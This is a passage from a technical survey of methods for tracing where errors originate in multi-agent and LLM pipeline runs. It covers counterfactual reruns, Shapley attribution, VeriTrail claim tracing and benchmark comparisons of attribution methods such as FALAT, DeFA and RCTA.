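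Restarting from an early step also reruns every later step, so a harmless step 2 can seem important because a decisive step 6 comes out differently. Comparing the result with reruns that keep the original action removes this effect, since the later steps vary in both cases. Shah instead reruns each step many times without correcting it and picks the latest step at which this still clearly changes the outcome. This finds the point where the run became bound to fail, which is closer to the inevitability definition than to the LongRCA one.

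When an error has several causes, testing one step at a time can miss all of them. In the chair order, either wrong figure is enough to make the total wrong, so correcting step 1 or step 2 alone never gives $4,200. Correcting both does, so a tester sometimes has to correct several steps together.

Other failures require two errors together. Suppose a wrong figure reaches the reader only if a lookup misreads it and a reviewer misses it. Correcting either error prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the errors in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the chance of failure. Here, whichever error is added second raises that chance from 0 to 1, and each comes second in one of the two orders, so each receives half. In a simulation with two joint causes and an irrelevant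 third step, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the causes and about 0 for the third step. Such shares can help a team divide its effort between the lookup and the reviewer, but the wrong figure still originated in the lookup.

Testing every step of a 20-step run, with five corrected and five original continuations each, takes 200 partial runs and about 1,900 further steps. Testing every set of steps would mean more than a million combinations, so Shah estimates Shapley values from a sample. Chen and colleagues tested only three suspects per run and checked only the three steps after each correction, partly because many runs had wider design faults that could still cause failure later. A test this short can show that a correction improves the next few steps, but not that it would have made the run succeed.

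### When estimates replace re-runs

Sometimes a team can't restore the earlier state, run all the repetitions, or safely repeat actions such as refunds and emails. It can then estimate the effect of a correction from the record alone. Researchers call this a static estimate.

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint. A language model labels earlier steps by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or made it visible, and a program links them in a graph that ends at the complaint. The model then proposes repairs. The program removes the repaired steps from the graph and calculates how much of the connection to the complaint disappears. A combination of repairs qualifies if it removes at least 80 percent of the connection and scores at least 0.65 out of 1 for resolving the complaint. Yang and colleagues rate each error on a simpler scale of high, medium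 or low, by whether fixing it alone would prevent or substantially reduce the failure.

No step is re-run to produce these scores, although they resemble experimental results. They rest largely on a model's judgement, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. On their own 50 runs, only about a fifth of the steps the method named were annotated causes. Static estimates are better suited to choosing which steps to read or re-run first than to confirming an origin.

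Tracing a single wrong figure may not require either method. In the Boeing run, comparing the researcher's output with the filing is enough, and a re-run would only be needed to show whether the wrong figure caused a later conclusion.

### How often people agree on the step

Human annotators often disagree about the origin, especially in long runs. The LongRCA project collected 310 pairs of labels, each from two annotators who had independently studied the same run. The annotators chose the same step in 40.3 percent of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3 percent. They were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent of pairs, which accounts for most of the disagreements. The median gap was zero when both annotators blamed the same agent and 42 steps when they blamed different agents. Annotators therefore seem to disagree more often about which event was the error than about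 where that event began.

Liu and colleagues report 77.9 percent initial agreement on the step. Their runs averaged only 7.6 steps, compared with 156 in LongRCA, so annotators had far fewer steps to choose from. The annotators also worked from language models' suggestions, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. But the researchers had excluded runs on which four models fully agreed, which probably removed easy cases. Given these differences, the two percentages can't show which definition is clearer.

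A tracing method's accuracy is usually the share of runs in which it names the step the annotators chose, so the score means little without these agreement figures. If each annotator independently has the same chance of finding the correct step, and they rarely choose the same wrong step, agreement of 40.3 percent implies that each is right about 63 percent of the time, because 0.63² is about 0.40. The same calculation gives 88 percent for AgentHallu. A method that scored 60 percent would be close to the accuracy of a person working alone on the long runs, but well below it on the short runs. If some runs are much harder than others, both estimates of human accuracy are too high.

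The final labels should be better than any one person's. For LongRCA, two experts resolved disagreements, and a last review removed 60 of 1,200 runs. But 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round of labelling had only one annotation before that review, so there was often no disagreement to alert the experts to a mistake. Allowing a margin of five steps doesn't make scores comparable across runs of different lengths, because five steps in each direction cover most of a 7.6-step run but very little of a 156-step one.

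Some comparisons between methods are still useful when labels are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues rescored six methods 10,000 times on the runs with several annotations, each time picking one person's label at random for each run. The same method came first every time and got between 21 and 26 percent of steps right in nearly all draws.

The standard used to judge the origin can change how models rank. Canale and Soulis ranked 13 models by how well their corrections repaired failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. GPT-6 Astra came first when the models were instead scored on agreement with the step that the other models chose most often. The repair scores were too close to establish a firm order, but the two rankings were only loosely correlated (0.43).

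*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps each annotator's answer instead of reducing them all to one. Its collection distinguishes steps that every annotator marked from steps that only some marked, and it records each annotator's reason and what they think the agent should have done. For the chair order, the record could include both the misread price at step 1 and the missed check at step 4.

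## Tracing one claim back through the steps

If a pipeline saves its intermediate texts, a person can often find where a false claim began by reading them in reverse order, without re-running any step. VeriTrail, a research method from Microsoft, automates this for pipelines that write from source documents, such as one that summarizes a book in several rounds. After a run finishes, it traces each claim in the final text back towards the source until it no longer finds support for the claim.

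Here, a source supports a claim if a careful reader would infer the whole claim from it without outside knowledge. A supported claim can still be false, because it may repeat an error in the source.

VeriTrail's graph has one point for each text, whereas many pipeline diagrams have one for each step. If a model summarizes five passages in one call, the graph has six points. Each text also has a stage number, which stays the same or rises along the arrows from inputs to outputs.

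### What simpler comparisons miss

Comparing the final text only with the source would show that the $71.2 billion in the Boeing report is wrong, but not which step introduced it. Comparing the claim with each intermediate text separately would work for the Boeing figure, because each text repeats it in full, but this method fails when a step correctly combines several texts. Microsoft gives the example of a final output that says a company bought two startups in 2020 to expand into healthcare. One earlier text mentions the first acquisition, another mentions the second, and a third describes the company's healthcare strategy. None supports the whole claim, so a tester who read them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the final step had made it up.

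Separate comparisons also require a lot of computation in large pipelines. One of the two pipelines Microsoft tested produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts, nearly all irrelevant to any particular claim. VeriTrail therefore evaluates the evidence from several texts together and uses the arrows to select which texts to check next.

### Extracting the claims

A trace has to start from a claim that makes sense on its own. In Singh and Pawar's example, the writer step describes costs as "rising 8.3% to $71.2B, reflecting supply chain disruptions". That phrase contains three claims:

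- Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion.
- The cost rose 8.3 percent over the year.
- Supply chain disruptions caused the rise.

The "significant cost headwinds" in the same sentence are mostly an interpretation of these claims and add little that anyone could check.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which extracts the claims for VeriTrail. For each sentence, a language model first removes anything unverifiable, such as opinions. It then tries to resolve ambiguous wording from the surrounding text. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims and adds any missing context in brackets, so a reader can see which words the model inferred.

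Careless extraction can introduce an error that wasn't in the pipeline's output. Microsoft's *Claimify* gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries have broken their obligations. If the extracted claim leaves out that condition, a checker will probably judge it false, since the organization generally works to reduce barriers. Someone tracing the claim would then search the pipeline for an error that exists only in the extracted version.

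Claimify reduces this risk by discarding any sentence that it can't interpret with confidence, even if part of the sentence is clear. In another example, a sentence reported a United Nations finding that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Because it was unclear whether the UN or the writer had drawn that conclusion, Claimify discarded the whole sentence, including the checkable finding about illness.

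In Microsoft's tests, 99 percent of the claims that Claimify extracted followed from their source sentences. But that figure doesn't cover the sentences it discarded, and a false statement in one of those never reaches the tracing stage. A team that uses such a program should have a person read the discarded sentences.

VeriTrail then splits each claim into sub-claims where it can. The claim about the two startups, for example, becomes one about the acquisitions and another about their purpose. The sub-claims help the model look for evidence on every part, but VeriTrail still judges the claim as a whole.

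### Selecting evidence and reaching a verdict

The first round covers the texts that the final step received. The program splits them into sentences and gives each sentence an identifier. A language model returns the identifiers of the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or any part of it, is true or false, along with a summary of those sentences. The program discards any identifier that doesn't match a real sentence, so every sentence in the trail exists in the run, but the model can still make mistakes in the summary.

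The model then chooses one of three verdicts:

- **Fully supported:** the evidence strongly implies the whole claim.
- **Not fully supported:** the evidence contradicts at least one part, only weakly implies it, or doesn't address it.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is ambiguous or conflicting, and neither of the other verdicts is clearly better.

If the model selected no sentences, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported". For intermediate texts, the model judges the claim from the summary, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" is unclear on its own. For source passages, it reads the full passage.

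### Choosing the next texts and stopping

After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", VeriTrail moves back only to the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. In one of Microsoft's examples, a run of GraphRAG, a type of question-answering pipeline, contains 17 texts, and its final answer claims that there have been legislative efforts to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the US. VeriTrail traces the claim from the final answer to text 15, then to texts 13 and 4, and finally to text 1, a source passage that quotes someone on a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices.

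After a verdict of "not fully supported", the search widens to the inputs of every text in the round, because the model may have overlooked the relevant sentence. If the search followed only the texts that supplied evidence, one oversight would permanently exclude the correct branch.

Source passages that have already supplied evidence also remain available for later verdicts. Otherwise, a claim could lose half its support when one half came directly from the source and the other came through an intermediate text.

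The search ends when there are no new texts to check or after q verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row, where the user sets q. Any other verdict resets the count.

Another of Microsoft's examples uses q = 2. The final answer claims that problems repairing electric car batteries contribute to weak retail car sales in China. One of the partial answers behind it says battery problems "may also contribute" to weak car sales but doesn't mention China. A text one stage earlier links battery problems to China's electric vehicle market but not to weak sales. The claim fails in two consecutive rounds, so the search stops.

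### The rule for naming the stage

To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last round whose verdict was "fully supported" before the final verdict of "not fully supported". The error probably entered at the stage that produced the texts used as evidence in that round. VeriTrail excludes source passages from this step because it treats the source as correct.

If the first q verdicts are all "not fully supported", as in the battery example, the error probably entered in the final text. If no verdict is "fully supported" and at least one is "inconclusive", VeriTrail can't identify the stage where the error entered.

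For the claim that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, the trace takes four rounds:

| Round | Text | Cost of goods sold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer's draft | $71.2 billion | Fully supported |
| 2 | Analyst's text | $71.2 billion | Fully supported |
| 3 | Researcher's notes | $71.2 billion | Fully supported |
| 4 | Filing | $63.1 billion | Not fully supported |

The last supported round is the third, and its evidence came from the researcher's notes, so the researcher step is the origin. (Singh and Pawar quote only the growth rate from the analyst's text. But the writer step received no other text and still wrote $71.2 billion, so the analyst's text presumably repeated it.)

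The other two claims can have different origins. The growth rate came from the researcher step or the analyst step, depending on which supplied the previous year's figure. The supply chain explanation probably came from the writer step, unless an earlier text mentions it. Correcting the researcher's figure would remove the false rise but might not stop the writer step from inventing causes in other reports.

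The claims need separate traces because one error can hide another. Suppose a person traced "costs rose 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions" as one claim. If the analyst's text didn't mention supply chains, it wouldn't fully support the claim, so the person would stop at the writer step and miss the wrong figure from the researcher step.

The value of q can also change the result. Suppose the analyst's text had left out the dollar figure and the writer step had received the researcher's notes as well. Both texts would then be in the second round, and the trace would still work. But if the writer step had received only the analyst's text and had correctly calculated $71.2 billion from the growth rate and last year's cost, a checker might fail to do the same calculation. With q = 1, the trace would stop there and attribute the figure to the writer step. With q =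 2, it would continue to the researcher's notes and find the figure there, but not in the filing.

### How well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims

Microsoft tested the method on two pipelines. The first summarized 22 novels, averaging about 118,000 tokens each, by summarizing short passages and then repeatedly summarizing groups of summaries. The second used GraphRAG to answer 20 questions about a collection of 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG extracts people, organizations and other entities from the articles, and the relationships between them. It then writes reports on groups of related entities, drafts partial answers from those reports, and combines the partial answers.

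The book summaries provided 734 claims and the news answers 560. Human annotators labeled 14 percent of the book claims and 26 percent of the news claims as not fully supported.

The strongest alternative was retrieval, which finds the source passages most similar to a claim and has a language model judge the claim against them. Microsoft also tested MiniCheck, a smaller model that estimates whether a passage supports a claim, and two models that received the whole source or as much of it as would fit.

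In the table, macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so the rarer unsupported claims count equally. The miss rate is the share of unsupported claims that a method accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it rejected. All values are percentages, listed for books first and then news.

| Method | Macro F1 | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
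|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 / 76.6 | 13.5 / 10.2 | 17.2 / 23.8 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 / 79.5 | 29.2 / 44.1 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Retrieval | 69.6 / 75.1 | 30.2 / 42.5 | 16.7 / 9.5 |
| MiniCheck | 62.2 / 72.1 | 39.6 / 56.7 | 22.3 / 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1 / 49.8 | 68.8 / 29.9 | 9.7 / 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source or most of it | 60.7 / 62.9 | 82.3 / 70.9 | 1.3 / 6.2 |

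Two other small models, AlignScore and INFUSE, reached a macro F1 of at most 60.4.

At q = 3, VeriTrail missed about as many unsupported claims as retrieval did, but it scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. At q = 1, it missed far fewer unsupported claims but rejected many more supported ones.

At these rates, 1,000 book claims would include about 140 unsupported ones. At q = 1, VeriTrail would catch about 121 of them and wrongly flag about 148 supported claims. At q = 3, it would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 31. The stricter setting, q = 1, therefore finds 22 more errors but raises 117 more false alarms. For 1,000 news claims, it finds about 88 more errors and raises about 152 more false alarms, which is a better ratio.

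The trade-off follows from the stopping rule. With q = 1, a claim needs support in every round, so one failed search for evidence rejects it. With a higher q, the claim can recover in a later round. At the highest useful setting, only the last round decides the verdict.

The best value of q also seems to depend on the pipeline. Microsoft tested more settings on a subset of the claims. On the book claims, macro F1 rose from 69.1 at q = 1 to 85.7 at q = 3. On the news claims, it fell from 80.7 at q = 1 to 76.9 at q = 3 and 74.6 at q = 5, almost the same as retrieval's 74.3. But on the full set of news claims, macro F1 was higher at q = 3 than at q = 1, so the scores don't show which is better for news. A team that plans to have a person review every flagged claim might reasonably choose q = 1 anyway.

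Following claims through the intermediate texts is necessary for locating errors, but it doesn't always help detect them. Microsoft tested a version of its method that still followed the links between texts but selected texts by similarity instead of having a model pick sentences. On news, this version beat ordinary retrieval, with a macro F1 of 77.7 against 72.2 when both used 15 texts at a time. On books, it did worse, at 61.5 against 66.6. The full method beat both, so its advantage on books seems to come from having a model pick the sentences.

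The human labels for news are less certain than the scores suggest. Agreement among the five annotators was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although it was 0.68 for claims that nobody had marked as uncertain. For 19 percent of the claims, the researchers used the label of one annotator, who was also a researcher on the project, instead of a majority label. For books, the researchers reused labels from an earlier project for 48 percent of the claims and labelled the rest themselves.

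VeriTrail's main scores come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method also had a higher macro F1 than retrieval. With Mistral Large, it had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones) but not the highest macro F1. Models from late 2026 are much more capable than all of these and would probably select and judge evidence better. But they would also improve the alternatives, especially those that read the whole source at once, so VeriTrail's lead could be smaller today.

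### How a wrong verdict misplaces the origin

Microsoft's researchers read 60 wrong verdicts from each dataset. When VeriTrail accepted an unsupported claim, the model had usually inferred too much or overlooked part of the claim. In one case, a character was eager to reunite with a man called Harry, and the model accepted the claim that he was her husband. In another, the evidence showed that NATO's member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, and the model accepted a claim that NATO itself had also done so.

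False alarms had more varied causes. For a claim about falling Nike sales in North America, the model found the right sentence but missed the heading several lines above it that named the region. In the books, the evidence was sometimes spread over many chapters. The model rejected the claim that the stories of three women in the novel *Weyward* are interconnected, because no single search found all the connections.

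Missing a heading is especially risky in financial documents, where a table's year and unit are often in a heading far from the number. A checker that reads only the line for cost of goods sold could compare the wrong year or mistake millions for thousands.

These mistakes also affect where a trace ends. If the model overlooks support in an early text, the trace can stop too soon, at a stage after the real origin. If the model sees support that isn't there, the trace continues too far and ends at a stage before the origin. A claim can therefore correctly receive the final verdict "not fully supported" and still be traced to the wrong stage.

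### Whether the named stage is right

Microsoft did not check the stages VeriTrail traced errors to against human labels. The annotators judged only whether the source supported each claim in the final text, so the macro F1 scores measure how well VeriTrail detects errors, not how accurately it locates them. Experts can label intermediate steps, and *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) uses expert annotation as the reference in its study of hallucinations in industrial agent workflows. Planting errors would also test location, because the tester would know where each one entered.

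The researchers compared 13 versions of VeriTrail on the books and 15 on the news, varying the model, the value of q and the input size. The overall shares of errors at each stage were very similar across versions. But two versions could give different stages for every individual claim and still produce the same totals. Even perfect agreement would not rule out a mistake that all the versions shared.

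With that caution, most of the errors seem to have entered after the first reading of the source. For the book summaries, VeriTrail attributed 20 percent of the errors it caught to the summaries of individual passages, 47 percent to the summaries of those summaries, and 32 percent to the final text. For the news answers, it attributed 41 percent to the reports on groups of entities, 22 percent to the final answer, and between 9 and 15 percent to each of the other three stages.

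These shares rest on few claims. Each version contributed an average of 24 correctly detected errors for books and 32 for news, and many of these were the same claims repeated across versions. The analysis also leaves out every error that VeriTrail missed. Still, although the $71.2 billion error began at the first step, the results are a reason not to assume that all errors do.

### What a trace costs

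With GPT-4o, tracing a claim at q = 3 cost an average of $1.20 for books and $2.12 for news. At q = 1, it cost $0.90 for books and $1.22 for news. Retrieval with the same model cost $0.12 and $0.04 per claim, and human annotation cost $1.65 and $2.41, but neither traced the claim through the intermediate texts.

Tracing a whole document costs more, because a book summary contained an average of 33 claims and a news answer 28. Tracing every claim with GPT-4o at q = 3 would cost about $40 per summary and $59 per answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash at q = 1 would lower this to about $3 and $4, and Microsoft reports that this cheaper version still outperformed the alternatives. These costs use prices at the time of the experiments.

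The search would take much more work if it had to read every text. The news graphs contained an average of 114,368 texts, but at q = 3 the search checked only about 1 percent of them per claim. In the book graphs, which had about 71 texts each, it checked 47 percent. A team can reduce the work further by first running a quick check against the source and tracing only the claims that fail it, but any error the quick check misses will go untraced.

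### Tracing a claim by hand

A person with the run record can trace one suspect claim without any special software:

1. Write the suspect statement as a single claim. Keep the date, unit, conditions and attribution, and trace any other claims in the sentence separately.
2. Check the claim against the source. If the source supports it, no step introduced an error, though the source itself may be wrong.
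3. If the source doesn't support it, open all the texts that the final step received. Mark the sentences that support the claim, and read them together in case the claim combines several.
4. Open the inputs of the texts with marked sentences and repeat the search. If support seems to disappear, check the other inputs and their sources before stopping.
5. Stop at the earliest texts that still support the claim. If the inputs behind them really don't support it, the steps that wrote those texts are the likely origin.
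6. Save the identifiers of the texts and the relevant sentences, so that someone else can check the result.

A text search quickly finds candidates for a number, but the same figure can appear in several forms. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, an automatic comparison missed about 3 percent of the planted errors because the record and the text used different scales, such as 71200 and $71.2B. Someone tracing the Boeing figure should therefore search for "71.2", "71,200" and "71200", as well as rounded versions such as "$71 billion".

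Two texts can contain the same number without both supporting the claim. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, a search for "317" would find it in both the lodging search result and the lodging agent's note, which would suggest that the agent had copied it correctly. Comparing the whole claim, "$317 for two nights", shows that the two-night reading first appeared in the note.

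## Finding the origin in a long agent run

Errors are harder to trace in an agent run than in a document pipeline. In a pipeline, each text has a limited set of inputs, so following them backwards from a claim quickly narrows down where an error began. An agent's model usually receives the whole history again at each step, so any earlier step could have influenced any later one. The record also mixes statements with plans, tool calls, retries and partial repairs. The origin may be a search that the agent never ran, and the agent may have later corrected a step that looks badly wrong.

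The failed runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps and about 182,000 characters. Half of them continue for at least 48 steps after the origin, and 28 percent continue for more than 100. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run, and two people who studied the same run often chose different steps as the origin. Several research groups have tried to automate the search, but on long runs even their best methods usually identify the wrong step. These methods can still reduce how much a person has to read.

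### Reading, scanning and halving

Three simple methods from the Who&When project now serve as standard baselines. All of them use a language model as the investigator.

A model can read the whole record in a single call. It receives the task and every step, then names the responsible agent and the origin of the error. It can see how the run turned out, but it has to connect events that may be a hundred steps apart.

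In a step-by-step scan, the model reads the steps in order and decides after each one whether the decisive error has just occurred. It can concentrate on one step at a time, but it has to judge each step before seeing the consequences. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, no earlier step contradicts the note of $317 for two nights. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps. A scan that flags 2 percent of harmless steps and stops at the first flag has a 77 percent chance of stopping within the first 72 harmless steps.

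In a binary search, the model picks the half of the record that contains the origin, then repeats this with that half until one step remains. A 156-step run takes at most eight choices, but one wrong choice permanently excludes the origin. If each choice is right 90 percent of the time, all eight are right only 43 percent of the time.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods with three recent models on the 184 failures in Who&When, more than two thirds of which have ten steps or fewer. Reading at once found the exact step in 15 to 18 percent of runs, scanning in 22 to 27 percent, and binary search in 32 to 38 percent. When a neighbouring step also counted as correct, the gap between the methods was much smaller, and reading at once rose to about 46 percent. A model that reads everything at once often picks a step next to the right one, perhaps because it miscounts,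 and printing a number beside each step is an easy precaution. Zhang and colleagues got at least 30 percent from the same method on the same runs with a different model, so details of the setup evidently matter.

### Separating sources from carriers

None of these methods records which earlier steps each step used. A step that passes on an error can look as wrong as the step that introduced it, and it is often closer to the visible failure. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model label the relations between suspicious steps before it chooses an origin.

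The model first describes how a correct run should look, using only the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It doesn't receive the intermediate steps yet, because they may be consistent with each other while sharing one early mistake. The program then cuts the record of the run into windows, and the model summarizes each window at two levels of detail. A step becomes a candidate for the origin of the error if it may have affected the outcome, conflicts with the expected behaviour, or shows a mismatch between the agent's reasoning, action and result.

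Next, the model labels pairs of candidates. The examples below apply the labels to runs from earlier sections.

| Label | Example | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The analyst step calculates growth from $71.2 billion | Blame moves back to the researcher step |
| Redundancy | The Boeing reviewer step rereads the text without new evidence | The reviewer step drops out |
| No influence | Two lodging notes describe different properties | Neither note takes the blame for the other |
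| Error shift | The writer step adds a supply chain explanation | The writer step stays as a possible source |
| Correction | The travel manager lowers a wrong food allowance | The corrected arithmetic error drops out |
| Dead end | No later step uses a search result | The search drops out |

FALAT keeps the three strongest candidates. For each one, the model judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. It selects the earliest step that meets both conditions, then compares that step with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each. The corrections are hypothetical because the program never re-runs anything.

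The labels help, but the layered summaries help more. With GPT-5.4-Mini, FALAT found 42 percent of the error origins in the 126 short Who&When runs, which have at most ten steps. It found 37 percent without the labels and 32 percent without the summaries.

DeFA also builds a dependency graph, but it shows the final judge both the candidate steps and how each error spread. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7 percent of all Who&When runs, compared with 43.5 percent for the best alternative. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but removed the links and their explanations, accuracy fell to 40.2 percent. This is good evidence that dependencies help a model choose between suspicious steps. However, the full method found the exact step in only 17.2 percent of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

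Some runs fail because the agents keep repeating an attempt that doesn't work, so there is no single wrong statement to trace. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that searches separately for spreading errors and for loops. With GPT-4o, the method found the origin in 50 percent of the short Who&When runs and 33 percent of the 58 longer ones. Without the loop search, accuracy on the short runs fell to 33 percent.

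Graph-based tracing can also work without a language model. *AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) builds a graph from the log and ranks steps by features such as their position and number of links, which takes about a tenth of a second. The method found 94.9 percent of origins in 550 synthetic runs. But Wang had placed 60 percent of the planted bugs in step 2 or 3, and ranking by position features alone found 87.3 percent of origins.

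### Comparing a step with its instruction

When one agent works on another's orders, the search has to settle whether the error was already in the order. Zhang and colleagues built their own method, RCTA, around this comparison:

1. A program splits the record into overlapping segments, and a model summarizes each segment and lists suspicious steps.
2. The model combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run.
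3. The program retrieves the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps. If a step belongs to an agent that carries out or checks work, the program adds the nearest earlier instruction addressed to that agent.
4. The model compares the steps with the instructions to judge whether the error began in an instruction or in the work that followed it.
5. The program checks that the named agent and step exist and that any cited instruction matches the record.

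A run of average length needs roughly eight to ten model calls.

RCTA identified the right step in two 162-step runs with each of four models, while five other methods failed with all four. One run is the software repair in which an instruction left out the connection between new code and an existing function. In the other, a lodging agent found no suitable listings and proposed using estimated industry-average prices. The researchers picked both runs as illustrations. The second has no logged handoff, so comparing steps with instructions can't explain RCTA's success there.

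The comparison seems to help mainly when the instruction is at fault. In 41 test runs where the origin was an instruction, RCTA found 51 percent of origins with the retrieved instructions and 24 percent without them. In 39 other runs from the same systems, it found 28 percent with or without them. Both groups are small, and the analysis was exploratory.

The search for an error's origin can fail at retrieval or at the final choice. In a test on 200 runs, the retrieved texts included the true origin 63 percent of the time, but the model's final answer was right only 28 percent of the time. The two steps therefore miss the origin in roughly equal shares of runs.

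### Accuracy on different runs and with different models

AgentHallu contains 693 fairly short runs that ended with a plausible answer, 443 of which contain an error. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the origin of 41.1 percent of the errors, compared with 8.7 percent for random choice. Even among these fairly short runs, GPT-5's accuracy fell with length, from 40.3 percent on runs of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on runs of eleven or more.

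The type of error mattered more. The five proprietary models located an average of 54.9 percent of reasoning errors but 11.6 percent of tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong argument. GPT-5 found 4.9 percent of the tool-use errors, below the 7.2 percent expected from guessing. A missing call leaves no text for a model to flag, and a wrong argument may look normal unless the model has the tool's exact input requirements. These models date from 2025, and the collection leaves out many easy cases, so current models would probably do better on ordinary short runs.

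LongRCA is much harder. On all 1,140 runs, using the lightweight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA found 24.1 percent of the origins, while the strongest existing method, ECHO, found 13.2 percent. In ECHO, several model analysts read summaries at different levels of detail and vote. Zhang and colleagues then tried five models on 200 of the runs, 40 from each of five sources. The table gives the percentage of exact steps found.

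| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at once | 7.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Scanning | 6.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Binary search | 7.5 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| ECHO | 13.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| FALAT | 2.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| RCTA | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 13.5 |

RCTA scored highest with every model, but the choice of model can matter as much as the method. RCTA with Qwen3.5-35B found fewer origins than GPT-5.6 Sol did by simply reading the record. The methods also weren't limited to the same amount of computation, so part of RCTA's lead may come from using more.

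Results for some of the strongest models of 2026 are available only on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models using only prompting.

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Longer runs: agent | Longer runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
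| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages come from only 63 short runs and 28 longer ones, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single run on the longer ones. On the short runs, CatchBench gives similar figures for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. Strong models can therefore find about half of the origins in runs of up to ten steps without any special method, but they do clearly worse on longer runs.

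Methods score much higher on planted errors than on natural ones, so high scores on planted errors are a poor guide to ordinary failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking program on the wording of labelled steps. It found 90.9 percent of the origins in Who&When Pro, a collection of runs with planted errors, but only 27.1 percent in Chen and colleagues' collection of natural failures. In Deng and colleagues' tests, reading the whole run at once found 68 to 72 percent of the planted errors and 15 to 18 percent of the natural ones. The planted runs average only 7.5 steps, so planting isn't the only difference between the collections. Before relying on a published score, a team should try the method on some of its own past failures.

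### Why FALAT scored 2.8 percent on LongRCA

Rafi and colleagues report that FALAT found 46.0 percent of error origins in the short Who&When runs with one model and 29.1 percent in the longer runs with another. When Zhang and colleagues tried FALAT on the full LongRCA collection, it found 2.8 percent, less than any other method they tested.

The copy of FALAT worked normally elsewhere, so a fault in it is probably not the explanation, though it would be the simplest one. The copy scored between 30 and 36 percent on Who&When as a whole. Combining Rafi and colleagues' own results for the two groups of runs gives 35 to 40 percent, depending on the model.

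Length probably explains part of the drop. FALAT summarizes each window separately, so it can miss links between distant steps, as its designers acknowledge. It keeps only three candidates and rechecks the two steps on either side of its choice, which covers much of a ten-step run but very little of a 156-step one. However, even in LongRCA runs of 10 to 63 steps, FALAT found only 4.1 percent of origins, while reading the whole run at once found 21.4 percent.

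The choice of model seems to matter more. Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Qwen3.5-35B made every other method do worse but raised FALAT from 2.5 to 11 percent. With the three remaining models, FALAT reached 14 to 18 percent. FALAT is a chain of model judgments, so an early mistake can make all the later judgments wrong, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash may handle one of the stages badly on these runs. A range of 11 to 18 percent is a fairer estimate of FALAT's performance on LongRCA, though still far below its published results.

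FALAT's test for an origin also doesn't fully match the LongRCA labels. In the Fort Lauderdale run, the annotators marked a note about a property that the agent didn't choose. Correcting that note alone would not have changed the budget, so FALAT, which keeps only steps whose correction fixes the result, should reject it.

### Following attention back through the turns

FALAT and DeFA rely on a model to infer which earlier steps each step used. Attention offers more direct evidence. As a language model produces each token, it gives different weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights show roughly which parts of the history it used.

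Looking at the weights once usually leads only to the most recent restatement of a fact. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service, where an agent promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The strongest signal leads to the message just before the promise, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The real sources are much earlier in the run. They are the customer's medical reason for cancelling and an insurance field in a booking record that the agent had looked up with the customer's ID.

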